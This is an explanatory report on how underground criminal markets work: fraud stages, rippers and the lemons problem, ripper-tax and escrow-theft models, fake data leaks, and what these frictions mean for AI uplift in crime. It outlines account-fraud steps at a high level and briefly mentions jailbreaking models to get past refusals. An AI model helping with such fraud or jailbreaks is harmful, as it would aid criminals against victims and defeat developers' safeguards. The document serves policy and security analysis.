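# Criminal market frictions and the real-world harm from AI misuse

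## Underground markets and the idea of uplift

An underground market is a forum, chat channel or marketplace where criminals trade goods, services and knowledge. Customers go there to buy stolen card numbers and passwords or malicious software, to find someone who can move money out of a bank, and often just to get advice. Few offenders can carry out every part of a profitable crime alone, so most depend at some point on strangers they cannot take to court.

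These dealings often go wrong. Some sellers are rippers, who take payment and do not deliver what they promised. Others deliver stale goods, and much stolen data never earns anyone money. A friction is anything that makes a criminal trade or operation cost more, fail more often or stay small.

Frictions matter to AI policy because developers and governments now have to judge how much more crime follows when a new model can do something criminals need. This increase is usually called uplift, which means how much more harm people can do, or how much better they can do at a harmful task, with an AI model than without one.

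### Where criminals trade

Some of the earliest markets that researchers measured ran on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), a system of public text channels. *Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007) analysed seven months of logs from one of these markets. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, an economic critique of such studies, Herley and Florêncio cite the 2007 study's counts of more than 100,000 active accounts on a single channel and an average of 465 card numbers a day that anyone who joined could see.

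Forums and marketplaces later took over much of this trade. Forum posts stay up, sorted into boards and threads, and some forums let members give one another reputation points. A marketplace looks more like an online shop, with categories, prices, seller ratings and reviews. Some of these sites are on the open web, and others are on the darknet, which people reach through Tor, software that hides its users' locations. Marjanov and Hutchings reviewed some fifteen years of research on stolen-data markets in *SoK* and found that the trade moved from forums towards short-lived shops and paste sites, where anyone can post plain text. The lifespan of a market fell steadily over the period.

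Police action explains part of that fall. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) reports that in June 2025 police took down Archetyp Market, a drug marketplace with more than 600,000 users and at least €250 million in sales since 2020. Two other large marketplaces closed soon afterwards. A new one, BlackOps, opened in July with 41,942 listings and had 63,979 by the end of November. Listings can therefore move to a new marketplace within weeks, but trust is harder to rebuild. Many marketplaces offer escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery, but this doesn't protect users if the administrators disappear with the deposits. Europol calls these "exit scams" endemic.

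Many criminals have responded by moving to smaller venues. Invitation-only groups let administrators vet members, and much of the conversation now happens on messaging apps such as Telegram and Discord. Newcomers with no contacts cannot get into the vetted groups and tend to start on open forums, which Europol regards as the main way into cybercrime. Cheating is also easiest in open venues. Herley and Florêncio argue that the IRC channels were a market for lemons, in which buyers cannot judge quality, so bad goods drive out good ones. The unskilled beginners who figure in many worries about AI misuse therefore tend to buy where sellers can most easily cheat them.

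### How crime became a service

The dependence on strangers developed over about forty years. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) trace it in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* from the 1980s, when a few fairly skilled people met on bulletin boards, built their own tools and broke into networks largely as an experiment. Larger communities formed in the 1990s, in which apprentices around a central elite ran other people's programs without understanding them.

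Selling those programs created a second business. The tools were hard to set up and use, so buyers needed help. Sellers found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the result. In this business, called cybercrime-as-a-service, sellers rent out parts of a crime, such as hosting or access, to customers who lack the skill to build them.

In one case in Latvia, seven people ran a service with 40,000 SIM cards and about 1,200 SIM boxes, which are devices that hold large numbers of the cards. The phone numbers were registered in the names of people from more than 80 countries. Customers used them to open accounts that could not be traced back to the customers, and did not need to know how a SIM box works. According to Europol, the service had supported the creation of more than 49 million online accounts by the time police arrested the group in October 2025.

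Renting changed what is scarce in underground markets. Much of the code, website templates and fraud scripts already circulates ready-made, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue that a key barrier to growth is the "boring" work of administration, customer management and cashing out. If they are right, a model that writes good code addresses a shortage that ready-made material had already largely relieved.

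### An account fraud and the strangers in it

Stealing from other people's bank accounts is an ordinary profit-driven crime. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) divides fraud into six stages, from technical tools to laundering. It bases these stages on 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments in nine communities on Dread, a large English-language darknet forum, and does not assume that every fraud goes through them in order. Five steps are enough for a single account fraud.

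A fraudster first needs tools, such as a page that imitates a bank's website, a server to host it, and perhaps a rented home internet connection that makes the traffic look legitimate. The fraudster buys all of these from sellers and has no way to check whether they are honest. Herley and Florêncio cite phishing kits, ready-made packages for imitating such sites, whose developers had hidden code that sent every captured password back to themselves.

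Harvesting passwords is slow, so many fraudsters buy stolen ones. The buyer cannot see an account's balance before paying for the login, and cannot stop the seller from selling the same login to others who will try to empty the account first.

A password alone is often not enough, because banks ask for further proof of identity, such as a one-time code. To get it, the fraudster has to text or call the victim, usually posing as bank staff. This requires untraceable phone numbers, a plausible script and fluency in the victim's language. A fraudster who lacks any of these can pay another stranger to provide it.

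Execution means getting a payment past the bank's checks, sometimes with forged identity documents. Members of Dread's banking community share tips on what particular banks are currently looking for, but a reader can test a tip only by risking an account.

The remaining step is cash-out, which means turning stolen data, access or funds into money the criminal can safely spend. The payment needs to go to an account that is not in the fraudster's name. This account often belongs to a money mule, a person who receives stolen funds and passes them on. The mule may keep the money, or the bank may freeze it first. If neither happens, the money still has to be converted into cash or cryptocurrency, which involves more intermediaries.

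The Dread data partly support the division of labour. Sundriyal and colleagues found that 71.6% of users posted in only one of the six stages, while 89 of 50,761 accounts were active in all three later stages (identity forgery, execution and extraction) and at least one earlier stage. Specialisation is one reason, but most users also post very little. Those active in fewer than three stages had a median of two contributions, which is too few to appear in three stages. A fraudster may also ask for help with laundering but handle everything else alone, without posting about it.

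### Capability, uplift and harm

People arguing about AI and crime often confuse capability, uplift and harm. Capability is what a model can do in a test, such as writing a convincing imitation of a bank's website. Uplift is how much more a person achieves with the model than the same person would have achieved with the next best alternative. Harm is what victims suffer.

Suppose a fraudster succeeds in 12 attempts out of 100 with a rented phishing kit and in 14 out of 100 with a chatbot's help. The chatbot's uplift is two percentage points, however impressive its pages look to an examiner. Someone who cannot write in the victim's language and cannot afford to hire someone who can might gain far more from the same model.

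Uplift at one step may also add nothing to harm. If a fraudster persuades ten victims a week but has mule accounts for only three thefts, a model that helps him persuade a hundred still leaves him with three thefts. If he has spare accounts but too few persuaded victims, the same model increases thefts until another step becomes the limit. Even a small gain of two percentage points, spread over a hundred thousand fraudsters with spare mule accounts, would add a great many victims.

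What a person can get out of a model also depends on access. Developers make models harder to misuse with safeguards such as refusals, monitoring, account bans and access limits. Users look for a jailbreak, a way to get a model to answer requests that its safeguards should refuse. With an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor users or ban accounts, because anyone can download the model's parameters and run it themselves.

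Security researchers often jailbreak a model in a laboratory and report what it will then do. Hughes, Collier and Thomas think these results are a poor guide to crime. They compare such jailbreaks to Rowhammer, an intricate attack on computer memory that works in experiments but is largely absent from ordinary cybercrime. An experienced team with good equipment can do things that a small-time fraudster cannot, and the fraudster would often have no reason to do them, since an old script costs less and already fits the business. This is a sound objection to inferring harm directly from a test. It is weaker as a forecast, because a technique that needs experts this year may be available as a finished product next year.

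The friction thesis is that obstacles between a model's capability and real-world harm prevent much of any gain in capability from leading to more harm. Hughes, Collier and Thomas describe a concrete version they call "vibercrime", in which criminals adopt AI piecemeal for coding help and basic automation, while the organisation of crime and its main business models stay much the same. Their reading of forum posts up to July 2026 tends to support this version.

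The opposing thesis is that AI removes the frictions themselves. A fraudster who can have a model write a phishing page does not have to buy a kit from a seller who may be a ripper. An agentic attack framework, software that lets an AI model carry out many steps of a network attack by itself, could replace several suppliers at once. Hughes, Collier and Thomas call the extreme case the "Stand-Alone Complex", a crime gang in a box that one person can run. Europol is closer to this thesis, holding that AI tools lower the barrier to entry and let criminals commit offences with less direct involvement. It forecasts that AI agents will raise the threat from online fraud "to unprecedented levels", though the same assessment describes such agents as a driver still in development.

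The disagreement depends on what the suppliers in an account fraud are selling. An AI model can plausibly replace suppliers of text, code or know-how. But a mule sells the use of a bank account in a real person's name, and it is much harder to see how better software could supply that. A threat model, which sets out who could cause a harm, by what steps, and what would stop them, therefore has to specify for each step whether an AI model could replace what the supplier sells.

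### How researchers study these markets

Most of the evidence comes from scraping, the automatic copying of public posts. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre at the University of Cambridge maintains the largest shared collection, CrimeBB. It holds over 100 million posts from 34 forums, according to *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 99 studies. *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre* (Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton, 2025) covered 203 publications. Sharing a collection makes results easier to check, but dozens of findings that seem independent can have the same gaps because they use the same data.

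Scraped forum data has large gaps. It leaves out private messages and invitation-only groups, and careful professionals seldom post questions in public. In Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues' survey, 96% of the studies focused on English-language forums. Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) also warn that some forums deal in repackaged malware and password lists that are years old, so a busy forum may have little to do with serious crime.

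A lack of forum discussion about an AI tool is therefore hard to interpret. Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue that if a tool really helped, guides and add-on services would appear on the forums, as they did with earlier tools. That is reasonable for techniques that spread widely, but it hardly applies to a competent group that keeps a good method to itself.

Advertised prices can also mislead. Sellers who run out of stock sometimes post an absurdly high "holding price" to keep an advertisement online, and some trade with themselves under second accounts to collect good reviews. Herley and Florêncio cite a tally by the security company Symantec that put the total asking price of stolen cards at $163 million and their potential worth at $5.3 billion, but neither figure is money that anyone received. Researchers who infiltrated a network of hijacked computers came closer to measuring actual revenue.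 Over 26 days, they observed 350 million spam emails produce 28 sales and $2,731.88.

Leaked databases provide some of the data that scraping misses. Rival criminals sometimes steal a forum's records, including private messages, and publish them. *Malware Finances and Operations*, a 2023 study of the malware trade, describes earlier work on leaks from six forums. But a leak is a single snapshot, and users who learn of it change their habits or leave.

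Test purchases would show whether goods work, but researchers mostly refuse to make them because the money would go to criminals. Some instead plant false credentials on a market and watch what happens to them. Marjanov and Hutchings count six such studies among the 31 they analysed closely. The method records how people treat free logins, which may differ from how buyers treat expensive ones.

Many criminals take payment in cryptocurrency, and most cryptocurrencies keep a public ledger. Investigators can use it to match advertised deals to payments until the money enters a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins to hide where each came from. One mixer that police closed in November 2025 had handled more than €1.3 billion in Bitcoin since 2016, according to Europol. The ledger also doesn't record what a payment bought or whether the goods arrived.

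Police files can settle both points. *Know Your Cybercriminal*, a 2023 study of a live criminal market, ranks police takedown data and leaks among the most accurate sources on revenue, though they mostly describe markets that no longer exist. *Characterising Cybercriminals*, a 2022 review of research on offenders, notes that there are also few prosecutions. The people police catch may differ from those they miss.

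Incident reports from security vendors and AI companies describe real attacks, often within months. The underlying data usually stays private, and vendors have a commercial reason to present a small experiment as a major trend. An AI company can monitor accounts on its own service but not copies of open-weight models running on other people's computers. Even an honest report that a fraudster used a chatbot doesn't establish uplift, because that depends on what the same fraudster would have achieved with a rented kit, which logs of the crime don't show.

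## Criminals who cheat each other, and what it costs them

A rented kit is a poor alternative to a chatbot if the kit never arrives or doesn't work, so how often sellers cheat affects how much uplift a model gives. Herley and Florêncio worked out in 2009 what widespread cheating should do to an open market, starting from a puzzle about prices. In one IRC exchange they cite, traders valued 40,000 financial accounts, with a face value of $10 million, at less than $500. A thief who couldn't empty the accounts should have been able to find a partner willing to do it for less than 99% of the money.

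Their answer is that buyers expected sellers to cheat and paid accordingly.

### How bad goods stop trade

The economist George Akerlof published the underlying model in 1970, with used cars as his example. In the version that Herley and Florêncio use, quality runs from 0 to 1 and every level is equally common. An owner will sell for any price above the item's quality, and a buyer will pay up to one and a half times its quality. If buyers could see quality, every item would sell. An item of quality 0.4, for example, would sell for between 0.4 and 0.6.

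Buyers can't see the quality of what they're buying, so they have to bid on the average. Suppose the going price is 0.6. Owners of goods with quality above 0.6 keep them, and the average quality of the goods still on offer is 0.3. Those goods are worth 0.45 to a buyer, so nobody pays 0.6. If the price drops to 0.45, more owners withdraw, the average quality falls to 0.225, and the remaining goods are worth about 0.34 to a buyer.

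At any price p between 0 and 1, the goods on offer have an average quality of p/2. A buyer values them at 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4, which is less than p. Above a price of 1, every owner would sell, but the average item is worth only 0.75 to a buyer. So no trade takes place at any price, even though every item has an owner who would sell it and a buyer who would pay enough.

### Cards, kits and cash-out services

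Herley and Florêncio list five conditions for a market for lemons. Sellers know more about quality than buyers do, they gain by overstating it, and honest sellers cannot prove the quality of their goods. Quality also varies widely or is low on average, and nobody guarantees it.

Sellers of stolen cards know more about the cards than their customers do. A buyer can test whether a card works by making a tiny payment, such as a $1 donation to charity, but this doesn't reveal the credit limit or how many other people have bought the same number. A buyer who reads code well could judge a phishing kit by examining it, which is how researchers found the hidden code in such kits, so Herley and Florêncio go too far in holding that buyers have no way of judging quality. However, a buyer with that skill has less need of a kit. A cash-out service offers nothing to examine, because its value depends only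 on whether the cashier hands over the money afterwards.

Overstating quality is profitable in all three trades. A card seller can sell the same number many times, and a cashier can keep all the money. Someone who hides code in a phishing kit profits even when the kit works.

Criminals have difficulty proving to each other that their offers are honest. One cashier's advertisement simply promised "you can trust me 100%". One seller on IRC posted a screenshot of a bank account holding $21,431.18, but anyone can alter a screenshot. Letting the buyer log in doesn't prove that nobody else has the password. The buyer could change it, but the bank would then usually email the account's owner. A kit seller can show that the fake page loads, but that doesn't reveal whether the kit contains hidden code.

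Little on the IRC channels made up for this. Payments were irreversible, and a seller whom others denounced as a ripper could return under a new nickname. Administrators gave a mark of trust to sellers who posted working cards as free samples, but a few cards seem to have been enough to earn it. Later markets added escrow and seller ratings, so this is the most outdated condition in the 2009 account.

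### Evidence of bad goods

Franklin and colleagues counted 100,490 distinct card numbers posted on IRC over seven months, and 13,347 of them (13%) failed the Luhn check, a calculation on the digits that catches typing errors. On an average day, 402 new numbers passed and 88 failed, a failure rate of 18%. Herley and Florêncio cite this study as evidence of low quality but report the failure rate as 22%, which is 88 divided by 402 rather than by the total of 490.

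None of these rates measures cheating. Free programs already generated numbers that pass the check, so a competent ripper's fake numbers would pass too. Franklin and colleagues suspected that the failures came from novices who didn't know about such programs. Many of the numbers also weren't for sale, because people had posted them as free samples or as part of a request for information.

Franklin and colleagues searched a commercial database of stolen data for 181 of the passing card numbers and found 51% of them, so at least half seem to have been real. They also searched it for about 3% of the 3,808 plausible US Social Security numbers and found only one. Either most of those numbers were invented or the database held few of them.

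The channels' own checking tools provide stronger evidence of cheating. An automated program answered users' commands, including one that was supposed to return the credit limit of any card a user typed in. Franklin and colleagues read the source code of one such program and found that it computed an answer from the card's digits without looking anything up. They believe that the administrators, who also awarded the mark of trust, used the command to collect other people's cards. Users issued it 129,464 times and gave away 25,696 distinct card numbers, about a quarter of all those in the logs. Use of the command generally rose over the seven months, which suggests either that new victims kept arriving or that many of the cards were fake.

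Sellers still pass off one product as another. In 2025 a group calling itself Babuk 2.0 gave its partners what it said was Babuk, a well-known type of ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Allender and Sirokova (2025), writing for the security company Rapid7, found that the program was LockBit 3.0. The tool for building LockBit 3.0 had been public since someone leaked it on Twitter in 2022.

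### The ripper tax

Herley and Florêncio treat the loss to rippers as a tax on every trade. Suppose a buyer pays a price p for each stolen card, and a working card brings in V on average. Rippers supply a share q of the cards, and theirs are worthless. The buyer can then expect to take in (1 − q)V per card. He also wants a margin m on his money, where m = 1 means doubling it, so he buys only as long as (1 − q)V is at least (1 + m)p. If rippers keep arriving until buyers are only just willing to stay, the two amounts are equal and

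q = 1 − (1 + m)p/V.

For V, Herley and Florêncio start from a typical fraud loss of $350 per card and assume that banks stop 90% of it, which leaves $35. They take a price of $3.50 from the range that sellers were asking, and a buyer who wants to double his money. This gives q = 1 − 7/35 = 0.8. (Their text calls the good fraction q at this point, but it is 1 − q.)

In a batch of 1,000 cards, 200 work. Buyers spend $3,500 and take in $7,000. Honest sellers get $700 of the $3,500, and rippers get $2,800. If q rose to 0.9, only 100 cards would work and buyers would break even.

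Honest sellers bear much of the cost. Without rippers, the same buyer would pay up to $17.50 for a card. At q = 0.8 he pays $3.50, so a seller of good cards loses four-fifths of the price because other sellers cheat.

Herley and Florêncio also expect a high tax on theoretical grounds. A government that taxes a trade too heavily loses revenue as the trade shrinks, so it has a reason to stop. But rippers act independently, and one who holds back leaves more victims for the rest, so together they should push q up until buyers are close to leaving.

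The figure of 0.8 is an illustration, however, and small changes in the assumptions move it a long way.

| Fraud that banks stop | Value of a working card (V) | Price (p) | Margin (m) | Implied share of rippers (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $35 | $3.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 95% | $17.50 | $3.50 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 98% | $7 | $3.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | $35 | $12 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 90% | $35 | $3.50 | 4 | 0.50 |

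If banks stopped 98% of fraud, that alone would explain a price of $3.50, even without rippers. Low prices could therefore reflect widespread cheating, very good fraud detection, or buyers who want a large reward for risking prison. Herley and Florêncio mention all three but have no measurements to separate their effects.

Direct observation would settle the matter, but none of the studies they reviewed recorded a completed sale. Franklin and colleagues logged only public messages, while buyers and sellers arranged most of their deals in private ones. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Thoughts on "Internet Miscreants"* (2007) praised the study but noted that it doesn't explain how the researchers chose their channels, so it is hard to know how typical those channels were.

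The lack of observed sales is just as serious a problem for large estimates of criminal wealth. Franklin and colleagues multiplied 87,143 card numbers by a typical loss of $427.50, added the posted account balances, and reached more than $93 million. That total assumes every card worked, every balance was real and thieves took the full amount. They accepted that it probably overstated what the posted data was worth, though the people who posted it may have held more data that they didn't post.

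### Trusted gangs and newcomers

The simplest way to avoid the ripper tax is to stop dealing with strangers. A buyer who finds an honest seller keeps buying from them, and people who work together often enough may form a gang that does the whole job itself. The economist Ronald Coase explained ordinary firms similarly. Herley and Florêncio infer that the underground economy has two tiers: gangs and trusted partners, who avoid the tax and make most of the money, and newcomers, who trade in the open and pay it.

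They have some evidence for the upper tier. One gang, Rockphish, reportedly carried out about half of all phishing attacks at the time. The researchers who infiltrated a spam-sending network of hijacked computers also found signs that its controllers were running the spam campaign for their own profit. The campaign earned less than the fees spammers advertised, so a paying customer would have lost money.

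Newcomers can't easily move up. A gang has no reason to share its profits with someone whose skills or goods it can get anywhere, so a beginner with a few hundred card numbers has to sell them on the open market.

Someone who sells there despite such a heavy tax presumably can't use the goods himself and knows nobody who would do it for a smaller cut. Herley and Florêncio conclude that the goods on open sale are easy to acquire and hard to turn into cash. Asking prices support this. Sellers wanted between $0.50 and $12 for a card number with its security code, while cash-out services wanted between 8% and 50% of the total value. Even 8% of a $350 fraud is $28, more than the highest asking price for a card number.

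This conclusion also helps explain why trade continued, although under Akerlof's model it should have stopped altogether. In the model, owners of good items stop selling when the price falls because they would rather keep them. A thief who has ten thousand card numbers but can't use them gains nothing by keeping them, and will take almost any price. Good cards therefore stay on the market, and trade can continue at very low prices.

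It is unclear how much trade did continue. The IRC channels had more than 1,500 active nicknames on an average day, but about 45,000 of the 64,000 daily messages were repeats, mostly from scripts reposting advertisements. More than half of the nicknames lasted less than 40 minutes. About 5% lasted longer than 112 days, which might mean that some traders were building relationships.

Criminals in the lower tier cause harm even when they earn little. Herley and Florêncio compare a phisher who gets 100 passwords from every million emails with one who gets only one. The first steals far more, but both cause similar spending on filtering and customer support, and a similar loss of trust. Newcomers may also keep going while they lose money, because they hope for a big success and have read exaggerated reports of what cybercrime pays. A model that only helped people become unsuccessful phishers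 would therefore still cause some harm.

The two-tier picture best fits open channels with weak guarantees. Strangers can trade on a large scale elsewhere, as the drug marketplace Archetyp shows. Markets that keep q low through ratings or escrow are less of a market for lemons.

### Flooding a market on purpose

If bad goods can stop trade, the police or anyone else could supply them deliberately. Franklin and colleagues proposed that defenders open many seller accounts, obtain the mark of trust for each, and take payment without delivering. Defenders could also falsely accuse honest sellers of cheating until those sellers lost the mark.

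Herley and Florêncio illustrate the idea with a market where 1,000 cards are on sale each day at $1.25. Each card costs its seller $1.00 to obtain and brings its buyer $1.50. Adding 1,000 worthless cards cuts the average value to $0.75, which is less than it costs to obtain a card, so trade stops. Adding only 500 would nearly stop trade, because the average value would fall to $1.00 and leave no room for profit.

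They then object to the plan themselves, because rippers already do all of this without encouragement and the markets still exist. Raising q also takes more worthless cards in a market that is already bad. If only 200 of 1,000 cards work, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 takes another 1,000 worthless cards, as many as the whole market offered. Sellers who have no other use for their data may also stay when the price falls below what the data cost them. Gangs that don't buy from strangers would hardly be affected.

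Flooding could still be useful if it kept beginners out. Franklin and colleagues expected that a market under attack might make joining more expensive, which would push it towards becoming a closed group that is harder to enter.

AI has made the worthless goods very cheap to produce. Morales (2026) reports in *Japanese artist creates 600 million fake records with AI* that Sogen Handa put the records on a deliberately insecure website for hackers to steal, so that buyers of stolen data would have to vet what they pay for. Udinmwen (2026) adds in *Could 600 million fake records poison the stolen-data market?* that Handa also wanted hackers to take worthless data instead of real people's details.

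No effect on any market has appeared so far. In the card example, the worthless cards are mixed in with good ones that look the same, whereas Handa's records form a single collection that has been in the news, so a trader who recognises it can reject all 600 million at once. A much smaller number of fakes spread through many datasets would be harder to avoid.

### AI-made samples and leaks

Criminals can use the same technology to cheat one another. A seller with a large database usually posts a few records as a free sample, which is good evidence only if a ripper would find it hard to fake. Convincing fakes that are easy to make should therefore raise q. On the earlier figures, if q rose from 0.8 to 0.9, a buyer who wants to double his money would pay at most $1.75 for a card, down from $3.50.

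In an early case, at the start of 2024, a forum user offered to sell data on nearly 50 million customers of the car rental company Europcar. The seller posted a sample of 31 accounts, according to Kasada's *Europcar*. Europcar denied any breach and thought ChatGPT had probably written the sample, because the addresses didn't exist and the names didn't match the email addresses. ITPro's *Nearly 50 million Europcar customer records put up for sale* reported that experts disagreed about whether AI was responsible. A current model could easily avoid such mistakes, so their absence no longer shows that a sample is real.

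Most of the fakes that investigators documented in 2025 and 2026 needed no AI. The security company Group-IB studied five Chinese-language sources of supposedly stolen data: two darknet markets and three brokers on Telegram. Such sources often post 500 to 1,000 messages a month, which would mean an unprecedented number of breaches if the claims were true. In June 2025 one seller advertised more than 600,000 credit card records from a bank in the Gulf. Group-IB traced the names and phone numbers in two sample records to a 2021 Facebook leak, and the passwords to a 2020 Eatigo leak, where they belonged to other people. Another broker used machine translation that turned the column heading "IP", meaning an internet address, into the Arabic for "intellectual property".

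Group-IB found that some of this data was generated but doesn't attribute it to AI. Old leaks are free and contain real people's details, so a buyer who calls one of the numbers may well reach the person named, which wouldn't happen with an invented record. Positive Technologies has also tracked criminals who present old databases as new breaches, so the practice extends beyond these five sources.

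In a separate guide to fraud on the darknet, Group-IB estimates that nearly 100% of the data on some Chinese-language marketplaces is a scam. Buyers and sellers there never deal with each other directly, and the listings include no samples that buyers could verify. In these markets, q appears to be close to 1, far above the break-even level for the card buyer in the earlier example. Yet one of them, Exchange Market, has operated since 2013. Perhaps new buyers keep arriving, as they apparently did on IRC. Listing recycled data also costs almost nothing, so sellers can continue with very few sales. And a list of real phone numbers may be useful to a telephone scammer even if it didn't come from a bank.

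Ransomware groups have a similar difficulty when they recruit. Many rent their software to affiliates, who carry out the attacks and often keep most of the ransom. Affiliates prefer a group with a record of success. In late January 2026 a new group called 0APT began to list victims, and GuidePoint Security counted more than 200 within about a week. According to the security company Halcyon (2026), the files 0APT offered as proof were either empty or endless streams of random data.

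In April a rival group, KryBit, broke into 0APT's servers and published its records. Halcyon's *0APT vs KryBit* (2026) concludes from the records that 0APT had invented all of its original victims, very probably to attract affiliates, and that the operation had little success. A Halcyon executive told CyberScoop that 0APT's ransomware did work, so the group evidently thought it needed a false record to find affiliates even with a working product.

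There is little direct evidence of AI-made leaks from the past two years. ThreatCluster's *July 2026 Dark Web Threat and Breach Reports Highlight Major Cybersecurity Issues* (2026), which summarises monitoring by the security company AhnLab, mentions some AI-generated false data among that month's breach claims but gives no count. AI may well have raised q in these markets, but nobody has measured it. AI could make little difference in markets where nearly everything was already fake.

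AI may also help buyers. Group-IB exposed the false bank records by searching for their contents in old leaks, and a buyer with copies of those leaks could check a free sample the same way before paying. A model could automate much of that work, or look for hidden code in a phishing kit for a buyer who can't read code. Careful buyers would then face a lower q than careless ones, although both would still be vulnerable to resold logins.

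## Reputation, escrow and guarantees between criminals

Buyers who can't judge goods can rely on someone else to guarantee the deal. Underground markets have long offered feedback scores, escrow and compulsory deposits, and a great deal of trade uses them. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, estimates in RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams* that Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace that opened in 2021, handled at least $31 billion before it closed in 2025. Customers would probably not have kept coming if most purchases there had been worthless.

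Campobasso and colleagues name two problems a criminal market must solve. Adverse selection, the lemons problem, arises before the buyer pays. Moral hazard comes afterwards, when a seller who already has the money gains by not delivering.

### Vouching and feedback

A newcomer to a closed forum needs members to vouch for him, while a newcomer to an open forum starts without a record. After each trade, the buyer and seller can rate each other, and the ratings stay attached to their nicknames, where later customers can read them.

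Feedback deters cheating because a good record is worth money. Suppose a seller's record earns him $500 a month more than he would make under a new name, and he expects to trade for another 20 months. Cheating openly would cost him $10,000, so he has no reason to cheat on a $1,000 order, but a $15,000 order would tempt him. Feedback therefore protects small purchases better than large ones.

A long record under one name also helps investigators. The sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus compares nicknames to brands in *Industry of Anonymity* (2018), which draws on 238 interviews with police, security professionals and former offenders. An offender who drops a nickname to avoid the police loses the reputation attached to it. Lusthaus also found that many offenders work with people they know offline, and so depend less on ratings.

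Ratings are easy to manipulate. Sellers can trade with their own second accounts or buy an established nickname, and a rival can post false complaints about an honest competitor. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group's Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) describes a fraud group whose operators bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames. The group seems to have wanted anonymity, but this trade also makes a familiar username weaker evidence of who is using it.

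*An Analysis of Underground Forums* (Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues, 2011) was among the first studies of the private side of forum trade. The study used leaked databases from six forums. Administrators banned members for "ripping" (cheating trading partners) and for running duplicate accounts. On two card-fraud forums, Carders and L33tCrew, means of payment were among the most traded goods.

Currency exchange was also the main business on HackForums, which Cambridge researchers describe on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, as the most popular online cybercrime community. The forum introduced a contract system for recording deals and later made it mandatory. In *Turning Up the Dial*, Vu, Hughes and colleagues (2020) analysed hundreds of thousands of these contracts from a two-year period and found that most were for currency exchange, usually involving Bitcoin or PayPal. Newcomers used small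 exchanges to build a record. These suit the purpose because each side can quickly see whether the money has arrived, but a completed $20 exchange is weak evidence that someone would deliver a $5,000 order.

Within a few months of the contracts becoming mandatory, trade was concentrating around a small group. About 5% of users took part in around 70% of transactions, according to the University of Cambridge. HackForums had an upper tier, as the IRC channels did, but its members traded with strangers, and newcomers had a way to start building trust. Vu and colleagues point out that openness is risky for criminals, because the information that protects them from scams is also evidence against them.

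### Escrow and arbitration

In an escrow deal, a forum administrator or the marketplace charges a fee to hold the buyer's money until the buyer confirms delivery. If the buyer complains instead, an arbiter reviews messages and other evidence from both sides and decides who gets the money. The security company Trend Micro describes forums that combine escrow with vetting, deposits and arbitration.

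An arbiter can check whether a payment arrived or a login works, but not whether the seller has kept a copy of the login. A buyer may discover hidden code in a phishing kit only long after the escrow operator has released the payment. Escrow is therefore good at stopping rippers who deliver nothing and much worse at stopping sellers of defective goods. Buyers can also lie, for example by emptying a stolen account and then claiming that the password never worked.

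Even forums with escrow and arbitration see a steady flow of complaints. *The scammers who scam scammers on cybercrime forums* (2022), by Matt Wixey of the security company Sophos, examined complaints on three such forums, Exploit, XSS and BreachForums. Members had reported losing more than $2.5 million to one another in twelve months. That total leaves out unreported losses, and some of the claims may be false. Calculating a ripper tax from it would also require knowing how much members spent, since $2.5 million is 10% of $25 million in trade but only 1% of $250 million.

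### When an escrow operator steals

Escrow protects buyers from sellers, but it leaves one operator holding many people's money. An operator who cares only about money stays honest as long as the fees he expects to earn exceed the funds he could steal today.

Suppose he earns F a month in fees, and each month there is a chance h that the market closes for good. He collects F this month, has a 1 − h chance of collecting it next month, a (1 − h)² chance the month after, and so on. These expected fees add up to F/h. If he is holding H of other people's money, honesty pays when

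F/h > H.

Suppose an escrow holder earns $40,000 a month in fees and his service has a 5% chance of closing each month. His future fees are worth $40,000/0.05 = $800,000, so if he is holding $2 million, he gains $1.2 million by disappearing with it. He would earn more by staying honest only if the monthly chance of closure were below 2%.

The formula ignores running costs and treats a dollar next year as equal to a dollar today, so it somewhat overstates the incentive to be honest. An operator who can reopen under a new name also loses less by stealing. But one whose customers know where to find him risks retaliation as well as lost fees.

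Theft becomes more tempting the longer the operator holds each payment. Growth alone doesn't have this effect, because fees and escrow balances tend to rise together. If the $40,000 is a 4% fee on $1 million of monthly sales, future fees of $800,000 equal 24 days of sales, and theft is more profitable once the operator holds more than that amount. Releasing payments quickly reduces the incentive to steal but gives buyers less time to discover defects.

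Police pressure raises h. An operator who thought he had a 1% monthly chance of closure may raise his estimate to 5% after police arrest a rival, and the same $2 million is then worth stealing. A crackdown can therefore cause exit scams on markets the police did not target.

In March 2015 the administrators of Evolution, a large darknet marketplace, disappeared with bitcoin reportedly worth about $12 million. Some marketplaces let users choose payments that need approval from any two of the buyer, the seller and the operator. The operator then can't take the money alone, but can still side with a dishonest seller.

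An escrow operator who never steals may still be working for the police. In July 2017 Europol announced that Dutch police had secretly run the darknet marketplace Hansa for about four weeks. During that time a US-led operation closed AlphaBay, then the largest marketplace, and many of its users moved to Hansa. Trades on Hansa still went through, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

### What strangers bought on darknet marketplaces

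These weaknesses did not stop the trade. Silk Road, which mainly sold drugs, opened in February 2011, and police closed it and arrested its operator in October 2013. *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem* (2015), by Soska and Christin, describes the series of competitors that followed. Soska and Christin repeatedly copied the marketplaces' pages and used customer feedback to estimate sales. Nesta, a British innovation charity, reports that they scraped 35 markets and estimated turnover at $300,000 to $500,000 a day. The method misses buyers who leave no feedback and counts sellers' fake reviews as sales.

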